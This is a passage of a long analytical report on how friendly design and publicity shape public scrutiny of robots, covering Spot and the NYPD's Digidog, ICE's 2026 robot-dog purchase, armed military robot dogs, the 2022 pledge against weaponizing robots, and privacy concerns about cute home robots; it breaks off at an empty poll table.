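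The Federal Communications Commission recently banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, and officials cited the robots' surveillance capabilities. But the rule depends on where a robot was made, and 404 Media expects it to help American makers such as Knightscope.

Cobalt has faced a different kind of scrutiny because its robots work mainly in private offices. Journalists can use public-records laws to request a police department's contract, but not a bank's. This alone could explain why more is known about the K5's matching functions, so the comparison cannot show that Cobalt's fabric kept anyone from asking what its robots can do. An employer can demand a full list of sensors before signing a contract, but its staff may know only what it tells them.

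### The companies in late 2026

Both companies now depend less on the robot itself. When Dean Drako, a technology entrepreneur, bought Cobalt in June 2024, it was already called Cobalt AI and was also selling software that filters alarms and monitors buildings remotely (Cobalt AI, 2024). Drako told Rothman (2024), in *ESX exclusive*, that the company had started with robots. In 2026, Cobalt AI's *Cobalt® Security Robot* page still offered them, with human specialists who can speak through them at any time. According to Cobalt AI, the robots can detect visible firearms and work with a building's own cameras and access controls. An employee who wanted to know what information the robot could gather about them would have to ask about the whole building's security systems, because much of that capability lies outside the robot.

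Earlier in 2026, Knightscope bought a company that employs human guards. Li told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, but that the combination "can be very powerful". Bosch (2026) reports in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* that executives discussed in November the rollout of a new robot, the K7, and how they planned to combine it with guard services. In September, Knightscope (2026) had announced a document that maps every human role behind its robots, from the first verified alert to the last person on the ground. This is close to what Marcu's participants wanted to know, but the company announced it through a financial newswire, where someone walking past a K5 is unlikely to see it.

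## Spot, the robot dog: dance videos and police work

Cobalt's and Knightscope's robots differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their looks. Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, allows a different comparison because its makers, artists and the police have presented much the same machine as a dancer, a weapon and a crime-fighting dog. It weighs 75 pounds (34 kg), is about the size of a German shepherd and has cameras covering every direction. With an optional arm, it can open doors and pick things up. Spot's fame as a dancer did not make its police work less controversial in New York, as it should have if friendly publicity kept people from asking hard questions.

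### From kicks to dance routines

Dazed's *How soon until Boston Dynamics’ viral robot dogs roam the streets?* (2021) traces Spot's fame to a video from February 2015, in which the robot walked through hallways, climbed a hill and kept its balance when people kicked it. By 2021, the video had more than 29 million views. In Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021), the communication professor David Gunkel recalls that many viewers felt sorry for "poor Spot". Spot had no face or fur, so people could evidently sympathise with it even though it had none of the features in the baby schema.

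Other videos had a colder reception. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* describes how researchers used software to score the tone of about 89,000 English-language tweets about the company's four-legged robots, posted from 2007 to 2020. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in most months. But in February 2018, when the company released a video of two robots working together to get through a closed door, 35.5% of tweets were negative and 28% were positive. In April 2020, when the news was about Spot helping hospitals to assess patients during the pandemic, 55.8% were positive. The robot looked much the same in both months, so people were probably reacting to what it was doing.

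These percentages are rough. The software misread sarcasm, and many people mixed praise with dread or joked that humanity was doomed. The researchers concluded that the software had overestimated positive feeling. The tweets also predate the New York police's use of Spot.

The dance videos were at least as popular as the early ones. A film of Spot dancing to 1960s rock and roll had 29 million views by April 2021, and another routine used the song "Uptown Funk". In April 2024, for International Dance Day, the company dressed a Spot as Sparkles, a shimmering blue cartoon dog, and filmed it dancing with a Spot without a costume. According to Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics gives Spot bot a furry makeover*, the company said it designed the costume "to explore the intersections of robotics, art, and entertainment". The video also advertised Choreographer, software that lets entertainment customers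 build routines from ready-made moves without programming each joint.

When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot online in June 2020, it gave a broader reason for managing the robot's image. Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by NDTV that the key goal was "to make sure people trust robots". The company had turned down a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house, because that would put the robot in a negative light.

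A dance video accurately shows how agile Spot is, which a photograph would not. But viewers learn nothing about the cameras and may not realise that a person chose the moves in advance. They could also underestimate the physical danger. Sparkles looks like a character from a children's programme, but Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warn that the robot is not intended for homes or for use near children, except as its documentation allows.

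### The charge that publicity softens a police tool

Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects even to the word "dog". She says in the Bloomberg article *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) that this "affectionate framing" makes the robot seem normal when it is "another piece of police technology". The Conversation makes a related point about the company's more serious publicity, which presents robots that save lives and never harm anyone. That image does not rule out military uses, since the US military has described its own robots in similar terms and funded the development of Spot's predecessors.

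Some coverage of Sparkles supports the critics. Popular Science welcomed the video as another occasion when people didn't need to think about a robot dog with a gun. But Deseret News reported that some commenters called the video, which had more than 2 million views in a month, "creepy" and "dystopian". The same article also told readers about the police and military uses that the costume was supposedly hiding. It described Roscoe, a Massachusetts police Spot that someone shot during a standoff, and a robot dog that fired a rifle in a military exercise.

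In 2021, the art collective MSCHF made the critics' point more forcefully by arming a Spot with a paintball gun for a performance called *Spot's Rampage*. Boston Dynamics had said that its robots were meant "to help, not to harm" and that its terms of sale forbade weapons. Hashimoto and colleagues, who later tested Spot's submissive crouch, cite the performance as an example of activists dismissing such statements as mere good intentions. MSCHF showed that nothing about Spot's body prevents a customer from arming it, so the ban depends on customers keeping a promise. But MSCHF used a paintball gun rather than a rifle, and its performance is weak evidence of how likely a police force is to break the same promise.

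### What people think after driving Spot

The best evidence on whether playful encounters with Spot change people's views comes from *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026), a study of a free exhibition in a shopping mall. Visitors drove the robot around obstacles for a few minutes, and Spot also danced three times a day. Before and after driving, 753 people aged eight and over rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel if they encountered a robot in each of five settings and how well Spot would work there.

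| Setting | Comfort before | Change | Suitability before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |

All ten averages rose. After driving, 73.9% of people said they felt excited, 12.2% nervous and 4.8% scared. Before driving, people thought Spot was very suitable for disasters but were much less comfortable about encountering a robot there, so people can think a robot is right for a job without wanting to meet it. Similarly, someone might want a police robot to inspect a bomb but not to stand in the lobby of their building.

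Driving the robot also changed what people wanted it to do. The share who mentioned entertainment or play rose from 7.5% to 19.4%, while the share who mentioned heavy labour fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. Their beliefs about what Spot's owners use it for may not have changed, since people could know that most owners are industrial companies and still want a robot for entertainment.

The experiment is a limited test of the critics' charge. Park and colleagues had no group that visited without driving, the visitors had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Everyone could watch the dances, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the dances from the effect of driving. Most importantly, they did not ask visitors about police work or what the robot records. Driving may even have made one belief more accurate, because people who have steered Spot with a controller know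 that someone else could be steering the next one they meet.

Visible signs of who is in charge may also matter. Park and colleagues cite work in which a leash or service vest made a four-legged robot seem safer and easier to approach. An experiment with 113 undergraduates used a timed word-sorting test and found an unconscious preference for Spot over a tracked vehicle when both were army reconnaissance robots. The students' stated opinions did not correlate with their test results. A dog-like shape may therefore make people like a robot slightly more than they say or realise, but students sorting words are in a very different situation from residents who find a police robot in their building.

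### Digidog in New York

The New York Police Department leased a Spot in December 2020 for $94,000, according to Slashdot's *New York Returns Its Police 'Robodog' After a Public Outcry*, which quotes an article in Wired. The department called the robot Digidog. Officers used it in only a few incidents, including a hostage situation in the Bronx and a call to a public housing building in Manhattan.

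Opposition to the robot grew as photographs and videos of it spread. Scientific American reports that some people objected to the expense, some feared for civil liberties, and many just found the robot creepy. In March 2021, city council member Ben Kallos introduced a bill to ban the police from using "weaponized robots". The department cancelled the lease in April, about four months before it was due to end.

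Officials disagreed about whether the public had understood the robot. In *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash* (Morris, 2021), John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, said people had found the language to "somehow make this evil" and blamed "bad information". But a spokesperson for Mayor Bill de Blasio said the mayor was "glad the Digidog was put down".

Miller may have been right about some of the fears, because Digidog carried no weapon. But Kallos did not need to believe it was armed to propose his bill, since a council can ban something before it happens. The other main objections did not depend on exaggeration either. Critics stated the cost of the lease correctly, and the robot's cameras could collect data in people's homes. Nobody seems to have surveyed New Yorkers about what they thought Digidog could do, so it is unclear how many opposed it because of a false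 belief.

The department could have corrected such beliefs by explaining the robot earlier. Wired called the department's conduct a model of how not to introduce new technology. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) reports that communities in several American cities reacted badly to police robots, and that police departments did not always answer requests for information about the robots' purpose. It suggests that people may feel more warmly towards delivery robots, but says researchers still need to test this.

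New York's lease of Spot is the clearest counterexample to the idea that friendly design prevents public scrutiny. The robot had a dog-like body, a playful nickname and years of popular videos, yet public pressure ended the lease within five months. The videos may even have added to that pressure, since Morris writes that the robot's feats of strength, such as helping to tow an 18-wheel truck, only made people more suspicious.

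The case is a limited test of friendly design because the police did not also try a robot with a plainer body or name, which might have met stronger or faster opposition. Spot is also not very cute, and a police robot shaped like a dog can remind people of police dogs, which bite. Putting a Spot dressed as Sparkles in the same lobby would have been a fairer test, although residents might well have found it insulting.

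The lease had ended, but in April 2023 a new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that Digidog would return. Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg that the department later bought two Spots.

### Design, context and timing

Gunkel told Scientific American that people's reactions to a robot depend on its design, the context in which someone uses it, and timing.

Gunkel contrasts Spot's design with that of PARO, a furry robotic seal that people love. Spot has no fur or face and was not built for company, and the way it moves can make it seem imposing. He considers movement especially important because people readily see personality in it. He cites a 1940s study by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers attributed personalities to a triangle and a square because of how the shapes moved in a short film.

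Context explains more about this case. The robot that alarmed New Yorkers was the same type that had drawn sympathy when engineers kicked it, so its basic design cannot explain the different reactions. In the kicking videos, people had power over the robot. In the housing project, police officers already had much more power than the residents, and Gunkel thinks the robot made the imbalance worse. He expected that people would have responded very differently if the police had used it to rescue someone from a fire or dispose of a bomb.

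The timing was also bad, because the public was questioning police budgets, militarisation and the treatment of minorities. Two years later, Adams brought back a robot with the same body and nickname. This fits the idea that timing mattered, but a simpler explanation is that Adams was a new mayor who wanted the robot.

Gunkel's account is plausible, but he gave it after the lease had ended, and context and timing are hard to separate in a single city. The tweets are some independent evidence that context matters, since people reacted better to Spot in hospitals than to Spot opening doors. A stronger test would be to show people the same police robot at a fire and in a housing project, then ask how they feel about it and what they think it records.

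### Robot dogs in fiction

Some critics compared Digidog with the robotic dogs that hunt people in an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about the dangers of technology. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, dismissed negative reactions to Spot as "fiction", saying they came from stories about rogue robots and a poor understanding of the technology.

However, the company's videos of four-legged robots had helped inspire the episode, "Metalhead" (2017). The publicity that made the robots famous also gave screenwriters material for frightening people with them, and critics later used the episode to argue against a police robot.

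Gunkel calls science fiction a "double-edged sword" for people who build robots. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek, and most people meet robots in stories long before they meet a real one. Roboticists can use these stories to explain what they are making, but people also judge real robots by the expectations the stories create.

In New York, those expectations were partly accurate. The robots in "Metalhead" hunt and kill on their own. A police Spot carries no gun and usually has an operator, who steers it with a tablet while watching live video. Someone who feared a killing machine overestimated its autonomy and the danger of an attack. But it was reasonable to suspect that police might use it to search for people, since it can climb stairs, open doors and send back video.

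Fiction can make people vigilant about the wrong things. A ban on armed robots would address the fear that *Black Mirror* encourages, but it would not limit how long the police keep video recorded in someone's hallway. Still, that fear led people to ask about cost and surveillance, which a pleasant story about a helpful dog might not have done.

### More than 60 police teams

Spot continued to spread after the New York controversy. In 2021, Boston Dynamics said that about 500 Spots were in use worldwide, only four of them by police departments. By November 2025, Kelly reports, there were about 2,000, and more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using them. The two police figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a number of robots and the second is a number of teams, but police use clearly grew much faster than the total number of robots.

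In June 2024, the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024) concluded that wide adoption of robot dogs by state and local police did not seem imminent. It accepted that the robots could be useful in bomb scares and hostage situations, but thought such events were too rare to justify buying many expensive machines. Sixty teams are still a small minority of North American police forces, so this conclusion was not badly wrong. Cost remains an obstacle. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two Spots, including accessories.

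Police have mostly described uses that Gunkel expected people to accept. Kelly writes that in 2024 a Spot in Massachusetts helped assess a chemical accident at a middle school. Police sent in another after a man in Hyannis took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The robot cornered the man, who "was stunned," according to its operator, John Ragosa. Police later arrested him with the help of tear gas.

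The Hyannis case shows how much Boston Dynamics' rules leave open to interpretation. According to the company's *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, its terms forbid customers to use robots to harm or intimidate anyone. Few people would object to a robot confronting an armed hostage-taker, but cornering a man until he is stunned is hard to distinguish from intimidating him. Police have also used Spot on people who posed no such threat. In Honolulu, they used one to interact with homeless residents, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026).

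We can't tell whether the dance videos made this growth easier. Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy, said police interest had surged over the previous two years, but police may have just found the robot useful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks we shouldn't expect familiarity to remove all unease. He told Bloomberg that robots are "disconcerting for a reason" and that too many of them could damage relations between the police and the public. He supports their use in situations that a department has specified in writing beforehand.

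### The immigration agency's purchase

On August 27, 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) posted a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spots. Cox (2026), in *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*, reported the plan the next day. It described a remotely operated robot for inspection, "situational awareness" and assessing hazards in places that might be dangerous for staff. According to ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026), the plan also mentioned securing the border and infrastructure.

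On September 25, ICE signed an order agreeing to pay $1,304,296 to RADeCO, a distributor that sells a modified Spot called Cerberus, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). The report does not include the number of robots. The money would buy about five at the $250,000 that Massachusetts paid for each Spot and its accessories, or 17 at the basic list price of around $75,000.

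Cerberus has thermal, infrared and high-definition cameras and long-range communications equipment. It can carry sensors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and its software sends their readings to a smartphone app that police and soldiers use to share maps and locations. *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that the robots are meant to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border, and these functions suit that purpose. But ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs ordered the robots, and Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package.

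How friendly the publicity is depends on the audience. Boston Dynamics presents Spot and Sparkles to the public, while its distributor offers bomb squads a robot named after the monstrous dog that guards the underworld in Greek myth. The public may still associate the robot with the gentler version. WSB-TV's *ICE plans to spend $2 million on robot dogs* used a photograph of Scout, a Boston Dynamics robot that had been part of a fair in Washington that July.

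ICE said that the robots would not replace officers or human judgment. Berkemeyer's *ICE to spend $2 million on strange new kind of K-9 unit* reports that a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security told NBC News the robots would not make arrests. That leaves open whether officers may use them to find or follow people they intend to arrest.

When asked about the plan, Boston Dynamics stressed that it strictly prohibits any attempt to arm its robots. As with the K5, people need to know more than whether the robot is armed. FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* reports that privacy advocates asked how long ICE would store the robots' data and whether it would use face recognition. Boston Dynamics had said that four robots guarding World Cup sites that summer could not recognise faces, but people cannot infer from that what ICE might do with video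 from its own robots.

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers Boston Dynamics' prohibitions nearly useless in the field. He told FedScoop that if ICE agents were using robots to corral migrants, the only practical checks would be the operator, the government's network setup, and the prospect of later lawsuits or public pressure. In his scenario, the company could not intervene in time. Boston Dynamics did not tell WBUR, a Boston radio station, what it would do if a customer broke its rules, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026).

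The plan quickly drew public attention, and Spot's fame probably helped. FedScoop writes that the plan dominated headlines, although it cost little compared with the $16.7 million that ICE was spending on electric-shock gloves. But the attention did not lead to effective oversight. ICE signed the order 29 days after posting its plan, without competing bids. It had asked about robot dogs on the market in a separate notice, described in Fortune's *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (2026), but it never posted the purchase itself on the government's contracting website.

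The robots' looks probably had little effect on this outcome. Sixteen senators asked ICE not to buy the gloves, which don't look cute, and the agency bought them anyway. Scrutiny had more effect in New York, where the department answered to a mayor who disliked the robot and a council that was considering a ban.

STPP recommends giving local governments more control over police surveillance equipment and passing a federal law on acceptable uses of robot dogs. A local law would help with a city's police but not with ICE, which is a federal agency. For now, one of the few specific requirements comes from the manufacturer, Boston Dynamics. NHPR reports that the company's terms require American police customers to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start. ICE's order ran until November 24, so the agency may already have its robots, but it is unclear whether it has published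 a policy or whether Boston Dynamics would act if it had not.

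## Military robots and the pledge against arming them

Armies and their suppliers rarely try to make robots look friendly. They advertise toughness and firepower, and the US and Chinese armies have both named four-legged models after wolves. Friendly design is still an indirect concern, because much the same body can serve as a toy, an inspection tool or a weapon, and people's feelings about one robot may affect how they respond to another.

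### From army research to a $1,600 robot dog

Between 2010 and 2020, the US Army funded a robotics programme that included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Boston Dynamics. Martina, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, traced two very different robots to that research. Gavin Kenneally, one of the Pennsylvania researchers, later founded Ghost Robotics. Its Vision 60 robot costs at least $165,000, and most of its customers are military or government agencies.

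The Chinese company Unitree used the same published research for its best-selling robot dogs, including the Go2, which it launched in 2023 for $1,600. An engineer who helped build MIT's Mini Cheetah told Martina that Unitree's Go series matched its dimensions almost "to the millimeter", though Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. In his 2016 master's thesis, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, listed "defense, security, family and education" as possible uses for his work.

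### Rifles on robot dogs

In October 2021, Ghost Robotics showed a Vision 60 with a gun on its back at the US Army association's annual convention in Washington. The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* identifies the weapon as a 6.5 mm rifle from SWORD Defense. In a press release, the company described the gun system as remote-operated and "intended specifically for military applications" (SWORD Defense, 2021).

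Some of the publicity drew on people's affection for dogs. Panorama.am's *Robot dog armed with sniper rifle unveiled in US* (2021) reports that SWORD called the robot "Warfighters best friend" on Instagram, while Ghost Robotics advertised its "latest lethality" on Twitter. Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* reports that the convention display carried the slogan "Robots That Feel the World". These slogans were for soldiers and military buyers and appeared alongside a plainly visible rifle, so they are unlikely to have misled anyone about what the robot was for.

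In July 2023 the US Army showed lawmakers a Vision 60 it called the "lone wolf", and an official told Roaten (2023) that the army was exploring how to add an infantry rifle to it. But armed versions remain unusual. Martina reports that Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly for surveillance and search.

China's best-known armed robot dog appeared in May 2024, during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Janes, a defence publication, reports that the Chinese army brought two robot dogs, one weighing about 15 kg and the other about 50 kg. Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) includes a picture from state television in which one with a rifle leads an assault into a building. KSL's *China's military shows off rifle-toting robot dogs* reports that the video also showed it hopping and lying down under a remote operator's control.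 AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* describes it as looking like a consumer product with a rifle bolted on top, with Unitree's name clearly visible.

Later publicity openly showed robots firing weapons. In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle on its back fires at a target. Kharon, an investigative firm, identified the robot from its logo as a Go2, which Unitree's website calls "a new creature of embodied AI". That July, spectators at a college in Chongqing cheered as a Unitree robot fired a rocket across an athletics field.

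By 2026, Chinese publicity had turned to larger "Robot Wolves" from a state-owned defence group. State television showed them in urban warfare drills in March and said they could carry small missiles and grenade launchers. According to Kharon, it also claimed that they could "autonomously identify and aim at targets", with humans making only the final decision to strike. In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) captioned its footage of robot dogs and drones "Robot Warriors". In December, shortly before an air show in Zhuhai, the article *机器狼“狼窝”来了 陆军无人化作战新星* (2026) promoted robots carrying rifles and ammunition boxes as a bigger draw for foreign delegations than stealth aircraft.

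An army that wants to impress its rivals has a reason to make its robots look more capable than they are, so viewers of its footage are more likely to overestimate the robots than to underestimate them. In another recent Chinese demonstration, a humanoid robot crawled and carried an explosive charge alongside three robot wolves, but it copied an operator's movements and could not act fully autonomously, according to 24 Канал's *Ползает и повторяет движения человека* (2026).

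Martina wrote in August 2026 that armies had not yet widely deployed walking robots on battlefields, although The Wire China reports that the robots have begun to appear in Ukraine. Use of ground robots in general is growing. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, adds that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

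### What six companies promised in 2022

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published a joint promise not to arm certain robots. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) says the companies had discussed the issue over the previous year.

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatory companies pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. But they said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

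| Case | Position under the letter |
|---|---|
| A signatory puts a gun on its general-purpose robot, or helps someone else to | Forbidden |
| A customer puts a gun on the robot without the signatory's help | The signatory promised only to review customers' plans "when possible" |
| Soldiers or police use an unarmed robot to scout or to watch people | Allowed |
| A signatory designs a robot specifically for combat | Unclear, because the pledge covers "general-purpose" robots |
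| A company that did not sign, such as Ghost Robotics, arms its robot | Not covered |

The letter does not define "weapon" or "general-purpose", and it includes no outside checks or penalties. It attributes the growing public concern to "a small number of people" who publicised makeshift armed robots, although a manufacturer had shown a professionally made armed robot at a trade convention a year earlier.

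The pledge's largest omission is military and police use of unarmed robots. The companies acknowledged that people could use robots to violate civil rights or intimidate others, but their firm promises were only about weapons. The pledge could therefore allow a robot that finds people for soldiers to shoot, as well as the camera-carrying Spots that the US immigration agency ordered in 2026. Gizmodo noticed a similar distinction in Boston Dynamics' publicity. The company complained that MSCHF's paintball-gun performance "fundamentally misrepresents Spot", but apparently did not object to images of its robots beside police or armed soldiers.

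The letter also has little influence over companies that never joined. In September 2026, the US Army announced five winners of a competition to explore military uses for humanoid robots, none of which was among the six original signatories. The tests included checkpoint security and firefighting. The robots are far from ready for combat, though. An engineer from one of the winning teams said that each individual requirement was beyond current technology (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*).

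### Unitree and its customers

Unitree's robots have been the hardest test of the pledge. After the 2024 exercise, the company denied supplying the Chinese army, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint (2024). In August 2025 it said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026) thinks this is more or less true, and argues in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that Chinese tax incentives, university purchases and technical standards bodies can bring a company's products to the military without any direct contract.

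US Marines armed a Unitree robot too, attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 in the autumn of 2023 to fire it remotely (Martina dates this to September and Kharon to November). If Unitree had no part in these modifications, it did not break its promise not to arm robots or support others in arming them.

Unitree's promise to review customers' plans is harder to defend. North University of China, which has a long history of weapons research, bought Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology", according to procurement documents that Kharon found. The documents date from December 2022, two months after the pledge. It is unclear whether Unitree saw them, but the university's reputation should have led the company to ask questions.

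Unitree continued to sell to universities with military links after the 2024 footage appeared. In March 2025, Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products. The university said they were for research and training, and many civilian laboratories buy the same robots. Still, a careful review would have examined a sale like this, and Unitree has not shown publicly that it carried out such a review.

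Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reports that Unitree unveiled its wheeled AS2-W a few weeks after an armed version appeared in military drills in Mongolia. If the army had the robot before its launch, it is less likely to have bought it through an ordinary purchase, although some customers may have received it early.

Outsiders may never learn how much Unitree knew about the army's use of its robots. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that the company could not legally disclose this under rules China introduced in March 2025. A voluntary pledge is hard to verify when a government can forbid a signatory to answer questions.

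### Washington's response

The signatories asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of their robots, but Congress turned its attention to China. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, reported that lawmakers asked the US military in June 2024 to examine the threat from Chinese robot dogs with rifles. That study would not restrict anyone who wants to arm a robot in the United States.

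The main measures since then have also concerned where robots come from. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on a list of companies it says support the Chinese military. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026) explains that the listing limits the Pentagon's own contracts but does not ban trade, and that the Pentagon does not have to publish its evidence. The import ban on foreign-made robots followed in July and covers only future models. At a congressional hearing in March, expert witnesses had proposed security audits and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese robots.

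None of these measures would stop an American police department from arming an American robot. The bill Ben Kallos introduced in New York City in 2021 addressed weapons directly, but it applied only to the city's police.

### Whether feelings carry over from one robot to another

People who have seen a robot dog dance or inspect a factory may be less wary when a similar one arrives with soldiers. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, making people who have seen a robot dog fire a rifle afraid of the one that inspects their local power station.

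Kharon notes that Unitree's four-legged robots performed before the 2023 Super Bowl and drilled alongside Chinese soldiers. Because the public has seen them in both roles, they would be a good way to test whether footage of a robot in one role affects what people believe about a robot in the other. No one seems to have run that test, so the evidence is indirect.

The word-sorting experiment gives some support to the first possibility, since students unconsciously preferred Spot to a tracked army robot. But neither robot was armed, and the students may have preferred Spot for its shape without having seen its videos.

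Press coverage suggests that a visible gun can easily overcome any such goodwill. The Popular Science writer found the unarmed Vision 60 an oddity, but called it a "fearsome chimera" once it had a rifle. KSL said the Chinese army was "essentially turning man's best friend into a killing machine". In that description, the resemblance to a pet made the weapon more shocking. Journalists want vivid comparisons, and their reactions may not be typical.

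Familiarity is more likely to mislead people when a robot has no visible gun. Someone who knows a robot dog only as an entertainer may not realise that its owner could arm it, as MSCHF did. Conversely, someone who has seen an armed Go2 and later meets a Go2 in a park would know that the model can carry a rifle, but would almost certainly be wrong to expect that one to shoot.

The signatories of the 2022 letter worried about the second possibility. They wrote that armed robots would "harm public trust in the technology", but cited no evidence. Unitree's sales show little sign of such harm. The company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, the year after its armed robot became famous. The Wire China reports that American universities, companies and local police stations were still looking to buy them, at a fraction of the price of Western models. But buyers can want a cheap robot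 whatever they think of the footage, and sales figures don't measure how bystanders feel.

Members of Congress became more suspicious of Unitree's unarmed robots. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to their presence in American prisons and called them "potential surveillance devices". His objection was about data and the company's links to the Chinese state. The armed videos may therefore have drawn attention to Unitree and led people to ask about surveillance, which the videos don't show, without making anyone think that its prison robots would shoot.

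### Bomb-disposal soldiers and their robots

People can also become fond of a military robot that nobody designed to be likeable. Julie Carpenter, a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 of them men, about the robots they worked with. The Christian Science Monitor reports that they named robots after their wives and girlfriends and felt a loss when one did not return. According to Harper's, some soldiers said they were angry about losing an important tool, but then added "poor little guy" or said they had held a funeral.

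But Schroeder found in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* that other members of the military considered their robots a nuisance.

Carpenter wanted to know whether soldiers' attachment to their robots affected their decisions, since a soldier who hesitated to risk a robot might put people in danger. The soldiers told her it did not affect their performance, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. They also said they were entirely willing to send their robots into minefields.

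If they were right, people can be fond of a robot and still treat it as expendable equipment. Unlike a bystander, these soldiers had training, controlled the robots themselves and knew from experience what the machines could do. Affection was therefore less likely to distort their beliefs than a bystander's.

The interviews are weaker evidence of what the soldiers did under pressure. Carpenter's sample was small and does not represent the whole military, and people in the laboratory experiments did not always act as their own ratings suggested. Bomb-disposal soldiers may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they hesitated to risk a robot.

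## Cute home robots that carry cameras

People who buy a home robot may become fond of it before they learn what it can do, whereas bomb-disposal soldiers learn what their robots can do first. Buyers then live with the robot's cameras and microphones every day. There is some evidence that people see a cute robot as more respectful of privacy than a plain one. But critics questioned the two best-known products almost as soon as their makers announced them, and buyers can find out at least part of what the robots do. The buyer's family, guests and cleaners have much less information.

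### The argument that cuteness is a dark pattern

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not make if they understood the consequences. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. In 2019, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots is also a dark pattern. They said it favours short-term pleasure over long-term decisions, weakens conscious choice, and produces feelings that make it easier to collect people's data.

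They set out much of their reasoning in an article for The Conversation. On short-term pleasure, they cite research that links cuteness to impulse buying. Borrowing a comparison from Jonathan Chapman, who studies how objects keep their emotional appeal, they liken a cute object to a film that opens with an incredible line and then just repeats it. A cute robot's charm soon fades, but the data it collected may still exist after the robot is gone.

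Impulse buying explains the purchase of a cheap gadget better than that of a $20,000 humanoid with a waiting list. The point about data is more convincing. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says that once a company has trained an AI model on someone's sensitive data, this is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Owners who tire of a robot and get rid of it still don't get those recordings back. The same is true of an ugly robot, so cuteness adds to the problem only if it persuades more people to buy one or to share more data.

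Lacey and Caudwell's point about conscious choice relies on Luke Stark, a digital media scholar who argues that warm feelings about a device make people less conscious of the data it holds. They add that cute robots look powerless. Of the robots they studied, which included Jibo and Kuri, some had no limbs, some could not speak and some could not move. Lacey and Caudwell thought designers had limited the robots on purpose, because engineers could have built one with limbs, speech and movement.

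They were almost certainly wrong about the engineering. Years later, home humanoids with legs and hands still needed human help with ordinary chores, so cost and difficulty are enough to explain the missing arms. But designers can still mislead owners without meaning to. An owner may see a robot without arms as harmless when the main risk comes from its camera and internet connection.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about 1X's NEO, a humanoid robot in a soft knitted suit, "learning skills based on your in-home data". The poll gives some idea of how people choose when someone tells them a robot uses their data.

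| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
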